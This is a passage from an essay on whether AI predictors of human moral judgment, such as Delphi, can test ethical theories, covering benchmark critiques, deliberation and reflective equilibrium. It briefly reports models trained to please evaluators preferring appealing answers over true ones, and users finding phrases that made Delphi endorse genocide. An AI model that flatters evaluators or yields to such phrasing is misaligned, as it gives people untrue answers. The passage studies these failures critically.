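We should therefore discount the commonsense result and can mostly accept the other four. Those four show that training on everyday judgments helps a model learn from few examples to predict other everyday judgments, about excuses, what people deserve and character traits, but not that Delphi had learned anything about deontology or utilitarianism as theories, for the reasons Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin give. The relative figures also make Delphi look better than it is, since a model that goes from 10% to 20% has improved by 100%.

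### General language models and human ratings

Psychologists have also tested whether chatbots with no special moral training can stand in for human participants. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from published experiments, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was similarly high across ages and genders.

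Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this result depended on familiar wording. A language model learns from sequences of words, so it should do well on scenarios that resemble text it has seen and badly on ones that look similar but mean something else. To test this, they took 30 of the scenarios and changed a word or two, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. Then they had people and several models rate both versions. Here are four of the pairs, with positive ratings for morally good acts and negative ratings for bad ones:

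| Scenario, with the change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking → taking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

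People's ratings changed far more than the model's in the first three pairs, and slightly less in the fourth. Across eight of the pairs, including these four, human ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.5. The correlation between human and model ratings fell from 0.99 with the original wording to 0.43 with the new wording. This drop is large, though eight scenarios are too few to measure it precisely.

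The original correlation was high partly because the scenarios were easy to sort. If half of them describe kindness and half cruelty, the ratings of a model that can tell the two apart will correlate well with people's, even if it can't make finer distinctions. Correlation also doesn't measure how extreme the ratings are. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly every original scenario a more extreme rating than people did.

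Schröder and colleagues found similar problems in Centaur, the psychology model that Binz and colleagues used to improve theories. They also found that models varied widely in their responses to the new scenarios. They conclude that psychologists should check a model against human answers for every new use.

There are reasons to be cautious about their test. Several of the new scenarios are bizarre (in one, a man keeps his wife from leaving Earth or talking to aliens), and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. A person who can't see the point of a question may just choose an answer near the middle of the scale. A model might also have read "shave" as a typo. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so current models may read the sentences more carefully.

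Still, the result matters for testing moral theories with a trained predictor. Philosophers often change one detail of a case, as Thomson did when she added a loop of track. A predictor that gives nearly the same answer after a decisive change would be useless for this, however accurate it is on average. Delphi's success with the 259 situations suggests that models can learn to handle added context, but those changes were of a familiar kind.

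### Context and emotion

Two studies from 2026 measured how newer models respond to changes in a dilemma that are known to affect people's judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. They then changed the description by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of "your family".

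Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stated benefits had the largest effect on most of them. A survey of 132 people found shifts of a similar size, but people responded most to family ties (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11) and least to stated benefits (8).

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether it would shift in the cases where people shift. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, the highest figure among the best models from each provider. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small older model, agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts in response to benefits and suffering correlated more strongly with people's shifts (0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering, against 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini). Because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about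 0.44 could easily be chance, and most of the correlations Sauter and Schirmer list are lower than that.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took contested situations from the same Reddit forum, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. They changed only the narrator's feelings, by adding a phrase like "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models rated each version from 1 to 7. Ratings generally rose with positive emotions and fell with negative ones. The effects were largest in a small model, Qwen-3-8B (+1.21 and −1.15), and much smaller in GPT-5.1 (+0.12 and −0.24) and Gemini 3 Flash.

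They repeated the experiment with the justice part of ETHICS, where two claims in each group of four are reasonable and two are not. A phrase about emotion made some models rate the unreasonable pair above the reasonable one in up to 20% of groups. GPT-5.1 did this in 3% or 4% of groups.

Four human annotators rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.8 for the original versions, 4.0 with a positive emotion and 4.1 with a negative one, so they didn't penalize negative emotions as most models did. This is weak evidence about people in general, because there were only four annotators, one of whom showed the models' pattern, and each saw all three versions of a situation, which may have encouraged consistent answers. Feelings can also be morally relevant. Remorse, for example, raised the models' ratings, and many people would say that someone who feels remorse deserves a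 milder judgment.

Models' answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models answered questions about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Asked whether it is right to report the crime, the models typically answered yes in more than 90% of cases, and closeness made little difference. Asked whether people do report it, they answered yes much less often, especially if the criminal was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves were close to those about what is right.

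The models had evidently learned that loyalty affects what people do, but their moral verdicts hardly reflected this. A researcher who asks a chatbot whether an act is right may therefore get the answer its developers encouraged, and asking what people do will produce a prediction about behavior. To predict moral judgments, the researcher would have to ask what people would *say* is right, which was not one of the experiment's three questions.

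## Using a trained predictor as feedback on moral theories

With a model like Delphi, a theorist can check a principle against thousands of cases in an afternoon. But the model's answers can correct the principle only if they meet three conditions. First, they must come from something other than the opinion being tested. Second, a false theory must tend to score worse against them than a true one. Third, they must cover new cases where rival theories disagree and which nobody has yet adjusted the theories to fit.

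### What a proof checker does

Proof checking in mathematics meets all three conditions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

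Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of anyone's opinion of the hypothesis. The rules work just as well on a proof that nobody has seen before. Many mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, and a model trained to predict their opinions would probably have answered "true" years earlier. That answer would have been right, but the model would have given it even if the mathematicians had all been mistaken.

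Mathematicians still have to choose the axioms and check that the formal statement means what they intended. In ethics, most of the dispute is about such starting points. A proof checker could confirm that "save the most lives" implies that the surgeon may cut up the healthy patient, but not that we should save the most lives. It could also confirm that Temkin's judgments about the electric shocks contradict each other, but it couldn't determine which one to give up.

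### Feedback on what people judge

A trained predictor uses human opinion as its standard, which is the right one for a theory of what people judge. It answers in seconds, whereas a survey takes days. It can also evaluate a hundred versions of the same case, each with one detail changed, without fatigue or earlier answers affecting the results.

The predictor's own mistakes lower every theory's score. Suppose it matches people's yes-or-no verdicts 92.8% of the time, which was Delphi's score on held-out judgments, and its errors have nothing to do with the theories we are testing. A theory that matches people 80% of the time will then agree with the predictor in this share of cases:

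0.80 × 0.928 + 0.20 × 0.072 ≈ 75.7%

A theory that matches people's moral intuitions 90% of the time will agree with the predictor in 84.2% of cases. When two theories are compared this way, both scores are too low, but the better theory still scores higher.

The ranking can be wrong if the predictor's errors favor one of the theories. Schröder and colleagues found that a small model gave almost the same rating to shaving an elder's beard as to cutting it off to shame him. Using a predictor like that would score too highly any theory that judges acts by how they sound. So when a disagreement between theory and predictor is important, the theorist should ask people to judge the case, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the patterns their network helped them find.

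### How a shared error reaches a theory

The predictor is much less useful to someone who wants to know what is right. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a model like Delphi can at best mimic the people who labeled its data, as they were at the time.

The usual training objective shows why. Suppose a share *q* of annotators call an act acceptable, and the model gives that answer a probability of *p*. Training tries to minimize the average loss:

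−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 70% of annotators approve of a vile act, the model does best by giving approval a probability of 70%, and a model more confident that the act is wrong would have a higher loss.

Talat and colleagues' example of a shared error is prejudice against Roma people, which is present in much of Europe and which a majority holds in some areas. In an invented case, it could spread from annotators to a moral theory like this:

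1. Researchers ask annotators about landlords who turn away Roma families. 70% call this acceptable, so the majority label is "acceptable".
2. A predictor learns from these labels. It also does well on held-out judgments, because they come from the same annotators and contain the same prejudice.
3. A theorist tests a theory which forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their ancestry. It agrees with the predictor on 85 of 100 cases, and ten of the fifteen misses are about Roma tenants.
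4. The theorist adds an exception for Roma tenants, which raises the score to 95. Even after the 2-point charge for an extra parameter, the Akaike criterion improves by about 43 points. The revised theory also does better on new cases, as long as the predictor is the judge.

The predictor and the theory now match the annotators' judgments, but all the evidence came from the annotators. The theorist might notice that the exception looks arbitrary, as Powers suggests Kant should have noticed about husbands and wives, but none of the scores would indicate a problem.

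Similar dilemmas kept 649 strange records from distorting the Moral Machine network's predictions, but in the Roma example the similar cases contain the same prejudice.

Talat and colleagues contrast moral judgment with a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the average guess was very close to the truth. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since it has no single answer that anyone can verify. A moral realist could reply that moral questions have right answers too. But if everyone had guessed too low, the average would have been too low as well. Weighing the ox would have revealed that mistake, and we have no comparable way to check moral judgments.

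The labels may also become less independent of the models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns of AI contamination in crowdsourced data. If annotators get their answers from a chatbot, a predictor trained on those answers will partly be learning from an earlier model.

### Cases with no settled judgments

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarians rank them by the mean. The sum is the mean times the number of people, so the two theories rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is the same in each. Collecting more labels about everyday situations, where nobody's choice affects how many people will ever live, therefore can't help us choose between the theories.

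Now compare ten billion people at a well-being of 100 with a trillion people at a well-being of 2, where a life at 0 is only just worth living:

| Outcome | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A trillion people at 2 | 2 trillion | 2 |

The larger population is better on the total view and worse on the average view. If we give descriptions of the two outcomes to a predictor trained on everyday judgments, it will still output a verdict, but that verdict may depend on little more than the pleasant associations of a word like "happy". Two predictors with the same accuracy on everyday cases could easily give opposite verdicts here.

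We can't collect the missing labels, because people have no settled judgments on these questions. Many philosophers find the total view's answer repugnant, while others accept it and point out that the alternatives have implications that seem about as bad. A large language model was trained on much of this literature and can summarize the arguments well. Its summaries may help a philosopher who didn't know the arguments, but agreement between the model and a theory would mostly reflect what philosophers have already written.

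### Optimizing against the predictor

A predictor that is reliable on typical cases may become unreliable when someone searches for the cases it rates highest. Suppose that one in every thousand candidate acts is terrible but gets the predictor's top rating by mistake. The chance of meeting at least one such act rises quickly with the size of the search:

| Candidates searched | Chance of including a terrible act with a top rating |
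|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The predictor is equally accurate in all three rows. But a search for the highest rating will select mistakes like these, so we can learn little about the result from the predictor's average accuracy.

Visitors to Delphi's website did this by hand. The query about genocide that creates jobs is one example. Another is a TechRadar headline about a chatbot that justified sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon if it created jobs. Once people found a phrase that worked, they could add it to almost anything.

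Theorists could run into this problem unintentionally. One might have a language model rewrite a theory hundreds of times and keep the version that best matches the predictor. That version will outscore the others partly because it reproduces the predictor's mistakes. A theorist who looks for counterexamples among the cases where theory and predictor disagree most will also find many where the predictor is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues had the same difficulty with their raw data.

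A mild search can still be useful. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose among sentences proposed by a program that writes short stories. Human readers scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for their moral and social implications than stories from the best alternative method, and the writing was no worse. Delphi chose from a few ordinary sentences, so it had little opportunity to make bizarre mistakes.

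The problem gets more serious when developers train a model to please a judge. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how models trained to match users' beliefs began to prefer answers that appealed to human evaluators over true ones. One protection is to keep some human judgments that the search never uses, and to stop when agreement with the predictor keeps rising but agreement with those judgments doesn't. This would catch errors that only the predictor makes, but not those that people share, such as the prejudice against Roma tenants.

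### Is Delphi only describing?

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe Delphi as a descriptive model and say they released its training data without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it. They started from many people's judgments of simple cases because choosing general principles would have required them to rely more on their own values. They also say that a model built this way will absorb its annotators' prejudices and needs top-down principles to correct them, an approach they find in Rawls's later work. They don't think Delphi is ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions.

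Talat and colleagues reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" can't avoid being normative. Researchers running a descriptive survey would expect people to disagree, and would report how many in some group disapprove. Delphi gives one verdict, which implicitly treats the average view as correct. Talat and colleagues also point out that many of Delphi's answers aren't moral judgments. For example, its answers "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee when pregnant concern health.

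The objection is strongest when members of the public ask Delphi what to do. A researcher can read "it's wrong" as a forecast that American crowdworkers would disapprove, without accepting that the act is wrong. But mixing moral and medical advice is a problem for researchers too, since a moral theory shouldn't lose points because it doesn't cover medical questions, such as those about soy milk.

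Correcting the model with principles makes it less useful for testing those principles. Delphi-Hybrid, for instance, partly relies on Bernard Gert's moral rules. If Gert's theory agreed with it more often than utilitarianism did, some of that agreement would come from the rules the researchers had built in.

Talat and colleagues worry more broadly that ethics develops through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a predictor would have treated the abolitionists' judgments as outliers. Researchers can retrain a predictor after opinion has changed, but its earlier predictions wouldn't have given anyone a reason to change their mind. This objection doesn't seem to rule out using a predictor as a fast survey, as long as philosophers keep arguing about the results.

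### Can there be a benchmark for ethics?

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) make the stronger claim that it is impossible to benchmark how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare with a system's answers. They argue that researchers who build one for ethics assume that objective moral truths exist, which philosophers dispute. Even if such truths exist, real life contains too many rare situations for a fixed set of examples to cover. They would rather ask how well a system matches certain values, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

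"Impossible" seems too strong. Driving tests catch bad drivers without covering every road. We also don't need objective truths to call a moral verdict mistaken, since on Street's view a verdict can be mistaken by the standard of what a person would value after reflection. But LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a score of 93% against crowd labels doesn't mean a system is right 93% of the time. A theory's rate of agreement with a predictor trained on those labels doesn't show how often the theory is right either.

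*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that test the moral abilities of language models and shows how common this kind of scoring is. Fifty-two of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd labels or expert judgments. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Thirty-three prompted the models for justifications, but none of the 69 tested whether the reasons a model gave were what led to its verdict.

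They also argue that there may be no good way to combine many people's judgments into one set of correct answers. Suppose three annotators agree that an act is wrong if, and only if, it breaks a binding promise:

| | Did it break a promise? | Was the promise binding? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

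Each person is consistent, but the majority labels together imply that the act broke a binding promise and wasn't wrong. A theory that includes the annotators' rule can't match all three majority labels, and a theorist who relied on a predictor trained on those labels might give up the rule even though every annotator accepts it. More annotators wouldn't necessarily help, since a thousand people divided in the same way would produce the same contradiction.

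Snoswell and colleagues therefore want to test whether models are reasonable. A reasonable model would avoid clearly unacceptable verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make understandable mistakes. This test suits subjects on which thoughtful people disagree, but somebody has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable. Most citizens of a slaveholding city would have considered the defense of slavery clearly reasonable.

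### Testing for competence instead of agreement

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, also looks beyond verdicts by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

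An appropriate answer is weak evidence of competence, because a model may be repeating something from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this as the "facsimile problem". The roadmap recommends questions that can't have been in the training data and that are designed to mislead a model that only predicts what people want to hear. Researchers should also repeat each question with different wording and formats. In one earlier study, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

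Other tests would change the details of a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the party and ignore the day. The roadmap says a clever test probably can't deal with moral differences between cultures, and suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

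A model that passed such tests would give a theorist better feedback than Delphi does, because it could show which consideration had changed its verdict. But whoever designs the tests must first decide which details matter. Everyone agrees that the day of the week doesn't, whereas the annotators who approved of turning away Roma families would have counted a tenant's ancestry as relevant, and their test would fail a model for ignoring it. Like Greene's work on personal force, such tests can show which features influence a verdict, but not whether those features should influence it.

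Researchers have begun to build tests along these lines. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* describes giving eight models 1,000 cases and changing morally irrelevant details. The models often listed a different number of morally relevant features after the changes, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. The paper notes that such tests are better at detecting failures than at proving success. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when pressed.

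Some evidence already suggests that good performance can hide a lack of competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a perfect predictor of people's answers to math problems would reproduce their errors. They also found that language models generally did better than non-experts on the short, tidy cases researchers usually use, but several did worse when the morally relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones.

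Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is much more optimistic. It claims that a current model will almost always give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. Even if that is true, the model may not be a good judge of theories. If its answers seem sensible because they match what educated readers already think, then testing a theory against them is still testing it against those readers' views. The model's arguments may be more useful than its verdicts, since a philosopher can check an argument without trusting the model.

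### Training on judgments made after deliberation

If the labels are the problem, researchers could collect better ones. Annotators might get the relevant facts, hear arguments on both sides and discuss the case with people it affects before judging it. A predictor trained on these judgments would estimate what people think after reflection, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind.

Little suitable data exists so far. Snoswell and colleagues think one of the field's most urgent tasks is to gather examples of good moral reasoning under a range of theories. The expert criteria in *MoReBench* are a start, but they are for grading reasoning within a theory, not for recording what people conclude. The corrections used to train Delphi+ are far more numerous, but annotators made them by reviewing Delphi's answers, without organized discussion. Since the 1990s, political scientists have run deliberative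 polls, in which ordinary citizens read briefing papers and discuss a subject before giving their opinions. These polls usually cover a few policy questions, far too few to train a predictor.

Deliberation also has to involve more than the fifteen-second pause that failed to reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

Longer deliberation costs more. For Delphi+, at least three annotators reviewed each of 78,131 queries, or about 234,000 judgments. If each judgment took twenty seconds and annotators earned $15 an hour, they would cost about $20,000 in total. At half an hour each, they would cost almost $1.8 million.

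A predictor may not need many deliberated judgments. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with fewer than two thousand training items. Paying three people to spend half an hour on each of two thousand cases would cost about $45,000, which a research group could afford. But a model trained on so few deliberated judgments might fall back on undeliberated opinion from its earlier training when a case looked unfamiliar. Researchers could check for this by leaving cases in which deliberation changed people's minds out of the training data and testing the model on them.

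Group discussion also makes judgments less independent. If ten people talk until they agree, one persuasive speaker may have determined all ten verdicts, so the group should count as little more than one data point. Having several groups discuss the same case separately would be better.

It is harder to settle who decides what counts as good deliberation. Somebody has to write the briefing, choose the participants and say when the discussion is over. A briefing on housing that left out the experience of Roma tenants could let a prejudice pass as a "deliberated" judgment, which would make it look more authoritative. *Governing AI through character* similarly argues that Anthropic's judgments are often built into its choice of principles, labels and thresholds before any model is trained.

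Researchers could address this problem by defining good deliberation without mentioning its conclusions, as Rawls did with competent judges. If they approved only discussions that reached the conclusions they thought were right, the labels would just repeat their own views. They could also publish their procedure before anyone deliberates, and have people with opposing views write separate briefings for different groups. If the groups reached the same verdict, the briefings would be a less likely explanation for it. If they didn't, the predictor should report the disagreement instead of averaging the verdicts.

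## Interpreting a good fit

Suppose a theory predicts 95% of the considered judgments that researchers held back while building it. Suppose also that the sample is large, nobody has discarded awkward cases, and the theory has few free parameters. Philosophers could accept all of this and still disagree about what it shows, because they disagree about what makes a moral judgment correct. Eggleston (2010) notes in *Practical Equilibrium* that comparing a theory with people's intuitions requires little more than that people sincerely hold those intuitions.

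### What the score means on each view

A realist needs to know how often the judgments are true. Let *a* be the share of judgments that the theory matches and *r* the share that are true. On a yes-or-no question, the theory is right if it agrees with a true judgment or disagrees with a false one. If its misses have nothing to do with people's mistakes, its own accuracy is:

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

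When *a* is 95%, the result depends almost entirely on *r*:

| Judgments that are true | Theory's accuracy if its misses are unrelated to people's mistakes | Lowest and highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 85% to 95% |
| 60% | 59% | 55% to 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| 40% | 41% | 35% to 45% |

So a theory that fits this well is about as reliable as the people whose judgments it predicts. A realist should be impressed by the fit if they think people are usually right, but has no reason to be if they accept a debunking argument against all moral intuitions.

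The score supports the theory more directly if moral truth depends on what people would judge under good conditions. Constructivists hold this kind of view, as do philosophers who say that an act is right if a fully informed, impartial observer would approve of it. They still have to allow for differences between the judgments researchers collected and the ones people would make after full reflection. If full reflection would reverse eight of every hundred judgments, a theory that matches 95% of the collected judgments would match between 87% and 97% of the final ones. Unlike realists, these philosophers don't have to allow for mistakes that survive full reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's later constructivism offers objectivity only for limited political purposes, so a good fit would support principles for a society's basic institutions, not a complete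 morality.

Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that people who call an act wrong are mistaken, because they are claiming that an objective moral fact exists and there are no such facts. In their view, a theory that matches 95% of moral judgments could be excellent psychology without being evidence that any act is wrong, just as a theory could predict what astrologers will write without being evidence for astrology. A high score doesn't refute error theorists, because they don't deny that moral judgments follow patterns.

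### Calibrating intuition

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) grants that reflective equilibrium has the same form as ordinary science. Scientists use a theory to project a pattern from what they know onto what they don't. How far we should trust the projection depends on whether the theory has the right pattern and whether the observations were sound. A score of 95% on held-out judgments is very good evidence about the pattern, but no evidence that the judgments were sound.

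Cummins doubts that anyone can show that they are. His example, which Irikefe discusses in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, is Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape and distance and see how it distorted them.

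To check moral intuition this way, we would need a list of correct verdicts that didn't come from intuition. Asking experts wouldn't help, because their intuitions need checking too. Using only cases that everyone agrees on wouldn't help either, because we already know everyone would pass the test. A complete and well-supported moral theory could supply the list, but then we could look up the answer to any moral question. Cummins concludes that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless", because we can calibrate it only when we don't need it.

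He also suspects that intuitions come from theories people hold without realizing it, and that these theories are probably inaccurate. If he is right, a theory that scores 95% may just be a good reconstruction of an inaccurate theory that people already held.

Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye doctor checks a patient's vision with a chart of letters, but the doctor has to see the chart too, and so does anyone who checks the doctor's eyes. Eventually we rely on eyes that nobody has checked. Logic has the same problem, because any proof that a rule of inference is reliable has to use rules of inference. If we don't give up sight and logic for this reason, we can't reject intuition just because it lacks an independent check.

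This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that intuition is as trustworthy as sight. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that we can check sight against touch, while intuitions don't seem to divide into separate senses. Irikefe objects that touch is uncalibrated too. But agreement between two uncalibrated instruments is still evidence that both work, as long as they would go wrong for different reasons. The closest equivalent in ethics is probably agreement between people from different cultures or with opposing interests.

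Avner Baz, another critic, adds that people who misperceive the world eventually run into evidence of their mistake, whereas a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary case faces only other philosophers' opinions. Irikefe answers with a survey that asked almost 700 American adults which of two photographs showed a larger crowd, a full one at Barack Obama's inauguration or a clearly half-empty one at Donald Trump's. The half-empty photograph was chosen by 15% of Trump voters, compared with 3% of non-voters. For some Trump voters, loyalty seems to have mattered more than what they could see. Still, anyone who doubted the answer could have counted the people in the photographs, and we can't settle the transplant case that way.

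#### Calibrating from easy cases

In 2012 Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed that philosophers might calibrate intuition much as Galileo calibrated his telescope. Galileo couldn't check its view of the moon directly, so he tested it on towers and other objects on earth, and had to assume that it worked the same way at greater distances. Philosophers would start with some judgments they have good reason to trust, and extend that trust to other judgments if they understood intuition well enough to expect it to work there too. Weinberg and colleagues doubted that anyone understood it that well yet.

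Irikefe thinks people judge a philosopher's example with the same skill they use every day to recognize that someone is being kind or cruel. In one study that Irikefe describes, people who found it more acceptable to kill one person to save several were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account. The correlation was only 0.25, but it suggests that people's answers to imaginary cases are somewhat related to their everyday attitudes.

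Irikefe would have us trust intuitions only about cases that could easily happen in the world as it is. Winning a lottery qualifies, even though it's very unlikely, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. A person splitting into two doesn't qualify. By this standard we could keep the transplant case but would have to drop Temkin's paradox, in which about 10⁶⁰ people receive electric shocks. Irikefe would also set the standard aside when experiments show that a particular case produces unstable answers.

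For a realist, the main problem is the judgments we start with. Citizens of a slaveholding city would have counted the judgment that owning slaves is permissible among their easy, everyday ones. They could have followed Irikefe's procedure carefully and extended their trust from that judgment.

### Organized prejudice

Brandt objected that strongly held moral beliefs may have no credibility. A harsher version of this objection is that the beliefs may be prejudices and reflective equilibrium may only organize them. Testing a theory on held-out judgments doesn't answer this objection, because consistent prejudices are easy to predict.

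Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010) discusses the judgment that killing at random is morally required. Someone could make this judgment calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. It would then satisfy Rawls's 1971 conditions, which restrict how people judge but not what they conclude. (His 1951 conditions would have excluded it because they required broad agreement among competent judges.) Suppose the person who makes this judgment finds principles that fit all their judgments and predict 95% of their new ones. Few of us would say that they now have good reason to kill someone.

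One remedy is to admit only judgments that are already justified. But then something other than reflective equilibrium has to determine which judgments are justified, and most of the justification would come from that. Defenders of the method mostly reject the remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people should decide what counts as justified during the process, with all the relevant theories in view. Knight compares the random killer to a creationist who follows scientific procedure but never questions creationism. The creationist's conclusions are unreasonable, but we don't blame the scientific method for that. Scanlon adds that we needn't call someone's principles justified just because that person searched conscientiously for equilibrium. We can find the point where their reasoning and ours diverged, and ask who made the better decision there.

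These replies are sensible, but they imply that agreement between principles and judgments doesn't guarantee justification, so a theory could score 95% and still be unjustified.

Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, tries to explain where the credibility of intuitions comes from. When two beliefs conflict, Fanselow would keep the one that contributes more to the coherence of the person's other beliefs. Intuitions that survive this process are credible because of that contribution. This gives the method a rule for deciding whether to drop the principle or the judgment. However, a widespread prejudice can contribute a lot to coherence. In a slaveholding society, beliefs about property, law, work and religion may all fit the belief that slavery is permissible, so giving it up would disrupt more than keeping it. Fanselow denies that the method has to favor the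 moral status quo, and tries to show this by applying it to the question of how much we owe the world's poorest people.

### Better than guessing

Someone who answered yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin would match 50% of the judgments on average, and the chance of matching at least 95 out of 100 is less than 1 in 10²². But a theory with that score has not necessarily found any moral truth.

Philosophers usually grew up with much the same moral teaching as the people who judge the cases, and they tend to abandon a theory if its verdicts strike them as monstrous. A theory could therefore score far above the 50% expected by chance whether or not it was true, even if its author had never seen the judgments in the test. Beating chance is impressive only if the author didn't build the theory from intuitions like the ones it predicts.

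Also, 50% may be the wrong baseline. If people call the act wrong in 80 of the 100 cases, a "theory" on which every act is wrong will score 80%. A theory that scores 95% closes three quarters of the gap between 80% and a perfect score, which is good but much less astonishing. The best comparison is usually with a serious rival theory on the same cases.

A good fit would be stronger evidence for a theory if someone had derived the theory from a general principle, such as Sidgwick's claim that one person's good matters no more than another's, before looking at judgments about cases. The theory would then match judgments that played no part in deriving it. But the principle's appeal is itself an intuition, so it may not be entirely independent of those judgments.

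For a realist, intuitions must also be right more often than not. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, imagines two people who want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and asks himself whether the act seems right, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren argues that studying how emotion or evolution produced our intuitions can't alone give us good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. Such research may remove a reason to trust intuitions, but it doesn't show that they are right only half the time.

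Killoren doesn't claim to have shown that Jeb does better than Matt, but a realist needs to show this. If we have no idea what *r* is, and consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, its average is 50%, and so is the theory's expected accuracy, despite its score of 95%. A small advantage could still matter in practice. Killoren points out that if a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, it makes sense to bet on heads without believing that the next toss will be heads. Similarly, a theory that is right 59% of the time might be worth following if we had nothing better, even though we shouldn't be confident in any of its verdicts.

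### What the misses show

If people sometimes make mistakes in their moral judgments, a true theory wouldn't match every judgment. The blog post *A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions* uses this point to defend utilitarianism. It describes a device that solves math problems with 90% accuracy. One equation matches the device on 88 of 100 problems, and a rival equation matches it on all 100. The post argues that the first equation may still be correct, since we should expect the correct equation to disagree with the device about ten times.

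That expectation is correct, but the twelve disagreements are still evidence for the rival. If the problems have yes-or-no answers, the device's errors are independent, and both equations were fixed in advance, the disagreements favor the rival by 9¹², or about 280 billion to 1. If a single fault in the device would have caused all twelve errors, they favor it by only 9 to 1. The post does mention that people choose some of the rival's constants, which makes its perfect score less impressive, and that the twelve problems are unusually complex. Its argument depends on those details. Similarly, to excuse their theory's misses, utilitarians need to show that the intuitions it fails to predict share a source of error or that the competing theories are too flexible.

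Eggleston suggests another way for a theory to accommodate an intuition. Utilitarianism implies that it could sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, which nearly everyone finds wrong. But a utilitarian may think it is good that people feel this way, because officials who didn't would probably punish innocent people much too often. In what Eggleston calls practical equilibrium, a theory is in harmony with an intuition if it implies either the intuition itself or that it is good that the person has it.

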